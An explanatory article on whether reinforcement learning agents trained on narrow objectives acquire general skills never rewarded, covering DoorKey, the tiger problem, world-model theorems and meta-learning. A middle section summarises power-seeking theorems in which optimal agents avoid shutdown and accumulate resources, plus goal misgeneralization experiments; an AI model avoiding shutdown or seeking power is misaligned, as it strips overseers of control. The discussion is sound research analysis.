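# Do narrowly trained agents acquire general skills that were never rewarded?

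## What it means for a skill to be general and never rewarded

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated room or a web browser, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Most objectives are narrow, meaning that they score success on one task or a small family of tasks, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze. Yet agents trained on narrow objectives sometimes learn skills that are not part of the objective, such as searching, gathering information or using objects as tools. In one experiment, simulated hide-and-seek players learned to build shelters.

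How often narrow training produces general skills, and how far those skills reach, matters for AI safety because some plans for safe AI depend on keeping each system narrow by training it for a single job. If narrow training mostly yields narrow skills, developers can infer a good deal about what a system can do from its training objective, but if it yields broad skills, they have to test for them.

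The evidence is easy to misread because people call skills with quite different histories "never rewarded", and they call a skill "general" whether it works in a few hundred similar mazes or nearly everywhere.

### How reward shapes an agent

In DoorKey, a standard test environment, a wall divides a grid of squares into two rooms. The agent and a key start in one room, the exit is in the other, and the door between them is locked. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 16-by-16 version. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the contents of a 7-by-7 patch of nearby squares, and picks one of seven actions, such as turning left, moving forward or picking up an object. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the agent reaches the exit or runs out of steps. Reaching the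 exit after $t$ of the $t_{\max}$ allowed steps gives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/t_{\max}$, so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55. The agent gets zero reward for everything else, including picking up the key and opening the door.

Training does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

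With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kayal and colleagues used, a reward counts for about 37% as much if it comes a hundred steps later. Training changes the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In current systems that function is usually a neural network.

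The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm then changes the network so that actions that preceded a high return become more likely in similar situations. The algorithm does not identify which actions mattered. In a successful episode, the agent picked up the key but may also have turned in a circle twice, and both actions are reinforced. Over many episodes, the effects of circling average out because it precedes failure about as often as success, but picking up the key continues to be reinforced because no episode succeeds without it.

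Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching an exit, which requires a key. Let $p$ be the probability that it picks up the key, $q$ the probability that it then reaches the exit, and $r$ the average reward there. Ignoring discounting, the expected return is $pqr$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $qr$, which is positive when $q$ and $r$ are, so training increases $p$ even though the reward has no term for picking up the key.

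It also follows that when $q$ is close to zero the agent has almost nothing to learn from, so it can fail to learn a skill that the objective requires. A beginner has to complete the whole sequence by luck before picking up the key leads to any reward. In the experiments of Kayal and colleagues, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, first reached the exit after 1.24 million steps on average, compared with about 15,000 in an empty room of the same size. A few lucky successes were not enough, since plain PPO still struggled with the large DoorKey grid over 40 million steps.

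*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning, and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for subgoals might pursue them and lose the game. The reward should specify the goal, and the program should learn how to reach it. Any competent chess program trained this way has skills that its reward didn't specify. The existence of such skills is therefore unsurprising, and most of the interest lies in how far they extend beyond the task.

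Partial observability means that the current observation does not reveal the full state of the environment. For example, an agent in DoorKey that walks past the key and turns away can no longer see it. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy can then act on the latest observation alone or use the history of observations and actions to estimate the hidden state. Looking around and keeping track of where things are can therefore raise the return, even though the agent is not rewarded for doing either.

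Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. The model has no environment to act in, and Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this stage as self-supervised learning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer or result is correct. A model solving an algebra problem is rewarded for the right final number, whatever it wrote on the way. In that respect it resembles the agent in DoorKey, but that agent starts from random weights, while the language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, some of it about algebra.

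### Three meanings of "never rewarded"

Suppose a trained agent fetches the key and unlocks the door. If it learned to do this because it led to the exit, fetching the key is an *instrumental skill*, meaning that it is not rewarded directly but raises the return during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "instrumental" in this sense for a related maze in which agents earn reward by opening chests. Collecting a key earns no reward, but opening a chest requires one.

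Whether a skill counts as instrumental depends on exactly what the designer rewards. If the designer added small rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, those skills would be directly rewarded rather than instrumental. The key-and-door grid in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), like the one Kayal and colleagues used, rewards neither step. Exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting new or unpredictable states, make skills harder to classify. With a bonus that shrinks as the agent revisits a state, Kayal and colleagues' agent first found the exit after about 0.5 million steps. Its key-fetching was still instrumental, but its searching was not, because the bonus rewarded searching directly.

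An *incidental skill* is a skill or piece of knowledge that the agent acquired in training even though it did not raise the return there. If we add a side room with nothing useful in it to the grid, the agent will wander in now and then while learning, and its network may end up storing where the room is. In the classic demonstration, a series of maze experiments that began in the 1920s, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to whichever they needed.

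Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that AI systems mostly fail at this kind of learning. They trained agents in mazes that each held 20 objects, 15 of which served as destinations. The agents passed the other 5 many times but were never sent to them during training. When tested on those 5, the agents did much worse than on the practised destinations, and some of their success could have come from wandering. The failure is striking because training also required the networks to reconstruct what they observed, so the agents could not simply discard the unused objects. Performance improved when the experimenters gave the agents records of relevant past episodes, but it stayed far from perfect.

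*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), however, found that language-processing networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. This is compatible with the earlier result if a network can contain information that the agent cannot act on. A claim about skills depends on whether the agent can act on the information.

The remaining possibility is that the agent already knew about keys. If its developers had first trained it on other games with locked doors, the exit reward might only have made it use keys more reliably. Key use would then be an *elicited skill*, one the agent already had from earlier training and that later training makes more frequent or dependable.

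This possibility always exists with language models, and Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take it seriously in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They trained models on mathematics problems with a standard reinforcement learning procedure but treated every answer as equally good. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over six benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3, compared with 40.6 after ordinary training with rewards. A stronger Qwen model improved only from 49.0 to 52.0 without rewards.

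Xiong and colleagues liken the effect to the rats' learning. Elicitation seems the more natural reading, since nothing in the unrewarded training distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their proof that the procedure helps also assumes that the policy producing the answers already tends to make better choices than the reference model. The scores are the best averages obtained, so they are probably somewhat inflated. Still, a large improvement without any information about correctness suggests that some of what looks like learning from reward is a model becoming more likely to use abilities it already had.

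A skill can be both elicited and instrumental, because "elicited" describes where the skill came from, while "instrumental" and "incidental" describe whether it helped increase the return. The labels also depend on the stage of training. For example, a final stage may elicit a habit of fetching keys that was instrumental in an earlier game.

### What makes a skill general

A skill is general to the extent that it works outside the situations in which the agent learned it. If every episode of DoorKey used the same layout, an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but it would fail if the key were moved one square. When the layout changes between episodes, the agent has to find the key wherever it is, which is a more general skill but still limited to keys. An agent that looked for whatever opens the way, whether a key, a lever or a code on the wall, would have an even more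 general skill.

Skills can be more or less general, whether or not they were rewarded. A memorised route, for example, helps an agent earn reward but is hardly general at all. A claim that narrow training produces general skills that were never rewarded needs evidence that the skills are general and that they were not rewarded, and experiments often supply evidence for only one of these.

### Four kinds of test

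The simplest test is to watch what the agent does. This can show that an agent is able to fetch keys in the situations observed, but not what rule it follows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The agent gathered keys, which looked like sensible preparation. But when the mazes had twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. The rules "gather keys" and "gather the keys you need" had produced much the same behaviour in training, but well-chosen variations can distinguish such rules. In another game from the same study, the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay. To find out whether it was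 heading for the end wall or just moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

Transfer tests measure generality more directly. Transfer means better or faster performance on a new task because of training on another, so the test needs a comparison with an agent that learns the new task from scratch. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) compares an agent that trains on DoorKey before moving to Unlock, where it only has to open the door, with one that starts on Unlock with no experience. A head start for the first agent would show that something carried over, but that might be fetching keys, steering, or just telling a wall from a door. The two tasks are also similar and share a room layout, so success would be weak evidence of breadth. A failed transfer is ambiguous too, because an agent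 may have a skill that the new situation doesn't trigger. Earlier training can even hurt performance, as when Kayal and colleagues first trained agents to produce varied behaviours without any task reward, and those agents later did worse than agents that started fresh.

Researchers can also look inside the network, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activations. For example, a probe could test whether the activations still contain the key's position after the key has dropped out of view. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that a network represents from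 information that affects its behaviour.

Interventions help show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, combining probes with patching, which replaces activations in one run with activations from another to see whether the output changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but patching those parts did not change the output. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe alone can therefore detect information the model doesn't use and miss information it does. This is most problematic for incidental knowledge, which by definition was not rewarded in training and often doesn't show in behaviour, so a probe may be the only evidence for it.

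The last approach, which reveals the most about causes of the four, is to remove or change one condition of training and train again. If a new agent trained on DoorKey without the locked door no longer fetches the key, the door was what made key-fetching worth learning. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the length of training episodes in a game with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy a monster on contact. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes picked up more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes, because it had met situations in which no monsters were left. When Lampinen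 and colleagues included only one destination in each training episode instead of several, agents with access to past episodes failed on the objects that had never been destinations.

Such comparisons require many training runs, because each condition needs several to reduce the role of chance. They also establish a cause only for the set-up tested. With large language models, researchers would most like to remove pretraining, but there the method mostly fails, because a model without pretraining could not write an answer for the reward to score. They can more easily remove the reward, or compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Because they can't usefully remove pretraining, it is much harder to distinguish elicited skills from newly created ones in language models than in an agent in a grid.

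## What theory predicts about skills the reward does not name

An experiment covers only the set-up tested, but a mathematical result can sometimes cover a whole class of tasks. Some results show which behaviour earns the most reward, and others show what an agent must know if it earns nearly that much. Neither kind guarantees that training will produce the behaviour, and much of the dispute over them is about whether it will.

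### Paying to find out

Gathering information is the clearest example of a skill that is not itself rewarded but helps an agent earn more reward. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates this with a puzzle that has since become standard. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

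Suppose the episode ends when a door opens and later rewards count in full. An agent that opens a door at once is right half the time, so its expected reward is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. An agent that listens once and then opens the door away from the sound has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 - 1 = -7.5$.

It can also keep listening until it has heard the tiger $k$ more times on one side than on the other. Each sound multiplies or divides the odds by $0.85/0.15$, so with a lead of $k$ the chance of choosing the right door is

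$$p_k = \frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}$$

Each listen moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. When the agent stops, the lead towards the true side averages $k(2p_k - 1)$, so the agent has listened $N_k = k(2p_k-1)/0.7$ times on average. The expected return is $10p_k - 100(1-p_k) - N_k$.

| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average number of listens | Expected return |
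|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best policy is to wait for a lead of three. This takes an average of 4.2 listens, each of which is penalised, and waiting for a lead of four would add more in penalties than the extra certainty is worth. In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game goes on, with later rewards discounted. Waiting then also delays the next prize, and Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is best. When they cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best lead rose to five.

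The usual measure of this benefit is the value of information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it as the expected value of an information-gathering action minus that of the best alternative. At the start of the one-episode game it is about 50 points, because the expected score is 5.2 after choosing to listen and −45 after opening a door. A single listen would still raise the expected score if it deducted any amount below 38.5 points.

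The incentive to listen comes from the agent's situation as much as from the reward. An agent that could see the tiger would open the other door immediately and collect 10. If the tiger were behind the left door in every training episode, the agent could learn to open the right door without ever listening. The payoffs are the same in both cases as in the original problem, so nobody could tell from the reward alone whether the agent will learn to gather information.

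### The same means for many ends

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many goals that capable agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. This idea is now called instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They model the world as a finite set of states, with rules for how each action moves the agent between them, and attach rewards to the states. A state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions:

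$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best return from state $s$ under reward function $R$, averaged over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction keeps the result finite as the discount factor approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

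Turner and colleagues then compare options by shuffling rewards among states. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or enter a room with two places to settle, and it seeks only to maximise its long-run average reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. With a thousand places to settle, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,001 cases. The general theorem is that if one region of the world contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, heading for the larger region is optimal under at least as many shuffles as heading for the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes possible. Under most ways of assigning reward to the game's states, the best policy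 therefore avoids dying at once, even though many of those assignments have nothing to do with the actual score.

The proofs assume an optimal policy and a finite world that the agent observes fully. They also require regions of that world to match, and irregular randomness can easily break the match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture that optimal agents that value the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

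Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue a means even if it would help achieve the agent's goal. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them would rob a bank, because they also care about other things. He makes a related point about shuffling an agent's rewards. If an agent's rewards make shutdown the best choice, most rearrangements of those rewards would make it avoid shutdown. But the agent maximises the rewards it has, so the rearrangements are weak evidence of what it will do. They would matter if training could easily have produced any of them, but developers don't choose objectives by shuffling.

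Another of his examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep, for instance. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem makes entering it optimal under most shuffles. If we accept that, a harmless trap would be an easy way to disarm most agents. If we reply that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states is no guide to behaviour in the original problem either. The theorem still holds, but its counts can't be read as probabilities, because they depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

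Counts of reward functions can be a poor guide to one narrow objective. In DoorKey, the grid with a locked door, reaching the exit ends the episode, much as shutdown would, and the reward falls with every step. The best policy therefore goes straight to a state with no further options. A designer who rewards finishing a job has already picked one of the less common reward functions that favor such a state.

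Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a qualified version of the convergence thesis. In many situations, no option gives more power than another in a sense that would matter to agents with different goals, so the usefulness of power doesn't help predict which option an agent will choose. He expects the thesis to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of near-absolute power. It is therefore least informative about the small, closed tasks in which researchers train most narrow agents.

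### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could account for intelligence as a whole, including perception, language, social skill and generalisation. In their example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them. None of these abilities needs its own reward, because each serves the goal of getting food.

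This is the argument from the tiger problem on a much larger scale, and it is plausible as a claim about which abilities would increase reward. It depends mostly on the condition that the environment is rich. A squirrel with a full feeding tray outside its nest would have the same goal but little use for memory. Silver and his co-authors did not guarantee that learning would be efficient, so the hypothesis does not predict how long it would take. They also said that the abilities that emerge would depend on the environment and the learning algorithm.

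Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They argued that a single number cannot account for the way animals and people balance several conflicting goals, and that an agent maximising one number would be too dangerous to use as a basis for general AI. The first argument is an objection to the claim about intelligence, but the second could be right even if that claim were true.

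In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One such task is to make the same choice in two rooms, whichever choice that is. If "left in both" and "right in both" are each optimal under such a reward, then left and right are each optimal in either room, so "left in one, right in the other" is optimal too. The two replies cast doubt on whether a simple reward could produce every skill, and on whether anyone should want to build an agent that way, but they give little reason to doubt that it can produce unrewarded skills.

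### Optimal behaviour and learned behaviour

An agent learns from the rewards it happens to receive while it is still bad at the task. In the tiger problem, suppose that it either opens a door at random or listens once first. Let $\ell$ be the probability that it listens, and $u$ the probability that after listening it opens the door away from the sound. Its expected return is

$$-45 + \ell\,(77u - 39.5)$$

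A beginner doesn't yet connect the sound with the doors, so $u = 0.5$ and listening lowers its return by exactly 1 point, the penalty for listening. Listening raises the return only when $u$ is above about 0.51. The pressure to raise $u$ is $77\ell$, which is strong as long as the agent listens fairly often and disappears if it stops. Most agents would probably get through this stage, because the pressure to heed the sound is much stronger than the pressure against listening. But an agent that gave up listening before it learned to heed the sound would stay at −45. Learning to wait for a lead of three is harder still, because the agent also has to learn to count.

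The choice of algorithm can determine whether an agent learns a skill the reward does not name. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) analyses a family of planning methods that handle uncertainty by solving each possible case as if its facts were known. In the paper's version of the tiger game, opening the safe door earns a reward of 100 and opening the tiger's door earns nothing. These methods value opening a door at 100, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would earn that much, but an agent that doesn't know earns 50 on average. They therefore assign no value to listening for the tiger and pick a door blindly. By contrast, the learning method in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) estimates how the game works from experience and then accounts for uncertainty when it plans. It learned optimal or near-optimal policies on a ten-step version of the tiger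 problem.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the earlier theorems from optimal agents to many decision procedures that are not optimal. This is an improvement, since no large trained system is optimal. The results require that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure towards other outcomes. This condition excludes some failures of learning. For example, if an agent never discovers a part of its world, changing the reward there will not lead the agent to go there.

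### When competence requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that already performs well and derives what it must have learned, whereas the results so far start from a goal and derive what would help achieve it. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities stay fixed. The paper also assumes that the environment has at least two actions and finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that every state can be reached from every other.

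The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far as input. A goal is built from simple sub-goals, such as being in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repair steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

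The condition on performance limits regret, the shortfall from the best achievable. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible policy})$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best policy would. The condition applies only to the agent's success rate, not to its architecture, its training, or whether it reasons at all.

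Richens and colleagues extract a world model from an agent by giving it choices that amount to predictions. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability $p$. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and must choose whether to aim for the gate opening at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 0 the sensible choice is "more", and when $r$ is 10 it is "at most". A good agent switches somewhere in between, and the value of $r$ at which it switches gives the estimate of $p$ implied by its policy.

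If $p$ is 0.3, the gate opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so the best policy switches at $r = 3$. Dividing by ten gives 0.3. The estimate is not always so neat, but more pulls make it sharper. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of transition probabilities without opening up the network. The error for each transition, whose true probability is $P$, is at most

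$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound on the error is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best policy needs depth 101 to reach 0.1, so even a rather poor agent must contain an accurate model if it keeps up its modest success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could know nothing about that outcome.

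Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The extracted models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The condition seems stricter than necessary, at least in small worlds.

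The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it, or even that the network stores it in one place. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether either is true.

The result also fails to hold for goals that require looking only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent for such goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If one lever is better than another, the agent only has to pull the better one, whether it works 51% of the time or 99%. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it without needing to predict anything.

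### Hidden states, random choices and average performance

The original proof covers agents that see everything and always act the same way in the same circumstances. Real agents usually do neither. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act partly at random, the shortfall $\delta$ must be below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that chose between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" by coin toss would always succeed at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices would carry no information. Below the limit, the error still shrinks with the square root of the depth, though with larger constants.

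Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the agent might choose between having the gate open on one pull and having it stay shut on $s$ pulls in a row. With $p = 0.3$, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.34, and that of four is 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers the failures when $s$ is 3 and the single success when $s$ is 4, so these two choices show that $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With a full set of such questions, the error falls almost in inverse proportion to depth, which is faster than in the original theorem. The agent also needs to be good at far fewer goals, though their number still grows exponentially with depth.

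The extension to hidden states has serious limits as evidence about trained agents. The goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the required events have happened. Moving at random carries no penalty because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. This matters because most training rewards quick success. The result also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent could achieve all such goals perfectly and know nothing about the underlying states.

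Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, approaches hidden states differently, by asking what the agent must know about the observable consequences of its actions. He requires good performance only on average over a set of test tasks, so the agent may do badly on some of them.

His proof treats each prediction as a bet. The agent bets on whether some outcome will follow a given series of actions, and it succeeds if the bet is right. Let $m$ be the distance between the outcome's probability and one half, and $w$ the probability that the agent backs the less likely side. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

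$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If an outcome happens 80% of the time, then $m = 0.3$. An agent that bets on the wrong side a tenth of the time is right 74% of the time instead of 80%, so the formula gives a regret of 7.5%. Conversely, if regret averages 3% over all the tests, wrong bets on outcomes at least this lopsided can make up no more than 4% of all bets. An agent with low regret must therefore know which way the lopsided bets go, but wrong bets on near coin-flips add little to its regret.

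The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent has heard left, left, right, and another has heard right once. Their latest observation is the same, but the tiger is 85% likely to be on the left in the first case and on the right in the second. An agent that cannot tell these histories apart will bet correctly on the tiger's position half the time on average, instead of 85% of the time. Any agent with lower regret on such pairs must keep track of the difference. It needn't store probabilities, though. Kaelbling and colleagues noted that a counter of how far one side leads is enough for the best policy.

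Plain bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proved that even perfect betting cannot, in general, determine the actual probabilities. To recover them, he has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies those odds. An agent that prefers betting on the outcome to a 60% lottery, but not to a 70% one, treats the outcome's probability as between 60% and 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

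No version of the argument shows that an agent must learn distinctions its tasks never test. Nayebi emphasises that if two histories call for the same bet on every test, an agent can forget the difference between them without doing worse. What an agent must know therefore depends on the tasks. In an overview of the field, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) similarly concludes, without the theorems, that good decisions often require an agent to capture the relevant aspects of its environment, but not every aspect.

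### Whether a narrow objective meets the premises

Taken literally, most narrow objectives do not meet the conditions of the result by Richens and colleagues. An agent trained on DoorKey has one goal and no way of receiving another, so nobody can ask it to choose between goals. That goal is also only three steps deep (fetch the key, open the door, reach the exit). At that depth, the bound allows an error of 0.5 in estimating a transition whose true probability is 0.5, which is no better than guessing 0.5 without any knowledge of the environment. And because the exit ends the episode, the agent cannot get from every state to every other, as the result requires.

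Richens and colleagues stress that their proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, and they suggest that simple tasks could lead agents to learn models that support much more general abilities. But that subset can still be large. Nayebi calculates that the number of goals in it grows with the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For the 20-state test environment at depth 50, that is roughly 100,000 goals, which together test every transition. An agent that does well on all of them must have mastered its whole environment, so few people would call the objective narrow, even if each goal is simple.

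Parts of the reasoning do apply to narrow training. An agent loses reward if it cannot tell apart two situations that look the same but require different actions. This is true whether it has one goal or thousands, which is why remembering the key's position can increase reward in DoorKey. A narrow reward can therefore force an agent to remember or to look around, but only as far as the variation in its training makes these skills useful for earning reward.

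This suggests that how narrow an objective is depends on how many different decisions affect the reward, and that the objective's wording is a poor guide to this. "Win the game" sounds as narrow as "reach the exit", but winning at chess requires good decisions in an enormous variety of positions, while reaching the exit of an unchanging maze requires only one route. An objective such as "give the correct final answer" could be very broad if the questions are varied enough.

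Even an agent that must have a world model does not necessarily have general skill. A perfect model contains enough information to plan for any goal in that world, as Richens and colleagues point out, but the agent also has to be able to use it for goals it was never given. We should not assume that it can, because the maze agents of Lampinen and colleagues often passed objects in training but did poorly when later sent to find them.

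The theory is better supported on when particular skills should appear. Agents should learn to gather information when something hidden affects the reward, when knowing it gains them more reward than they lose by finding it out, and when it varies too much to memorise. If any of these conditions is missing, agents have no incentive to learn the skill. Experimenters can add or remove these conditions, and some have done so with agents that learn to explore.

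## Experiments on exploration without an exploration reward

Ordinary training methods make an agent explore by adding randomness to its actions or giving it an exploration bonus. An agent trained in a single maze has nothing left to find out once it knows the maze, so it just walks to the exit. To test whether rewarding only success can teach an agent to explore, experimenters therefore have to keep putting it in new situations and leave it in each one long enough to use what it discovers.

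### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent with memory on many related tasks, so that it learns to adapt within each one. Much current work builds on two papers from 2016. In one of them, *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues gave an agent several episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same hidden place, and then moved it to a new maze. They call each series of episodes a trial.

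The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. Duan and colleagues keep the hidden state from episode to episode and clear it only when a new trial begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over the trial. Ignoring discounting, that is

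$$J = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[G^{(1)} + G^{(2)} + \dots + G^{(n)}\right]$$

where $M$ is a randomly drawn task and $G^{(i)}$ is the return from the $i$-th episode in it.

The agent therefore learns at two speeds. Its weights change slowly, over thousands of trials, while its hidden state changes at every step. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights, but the agent can still improve in a new maze because its hidden state records what it has found there.

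Exploration can become part of the policy because the agent remembers what it finds from one episode to the next. Finding the target once shortens every later episode in that maze, so training reinforces the actions that led to the discovery. Without memory between episodes, the discovery would help only once. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective.

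Duan and colleagues' agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. In 1,000 new mazes, it took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps in the first episode to 152 in the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly, and even this agent sometimes searched again for a target it had already found.

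The shorter second episode shows that the agent remembered something useful. It is weaker evidence that the agent explored in order to learn, because an agent looking for the target would search the maze in the first episode anyway. A better test makes the agent choose between collecting reward and gathering information.

### Giving up reward for information

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) set up such a choice with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, or arms, without knowing in advance how much each will give. Their agent had eleven arms and five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave 1 point and one gave 5, and the position of the 5-point arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1 point, but the amount identified the 5-point arm, so 0.2 meant the second arm, 0.3 the third,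 and so on.

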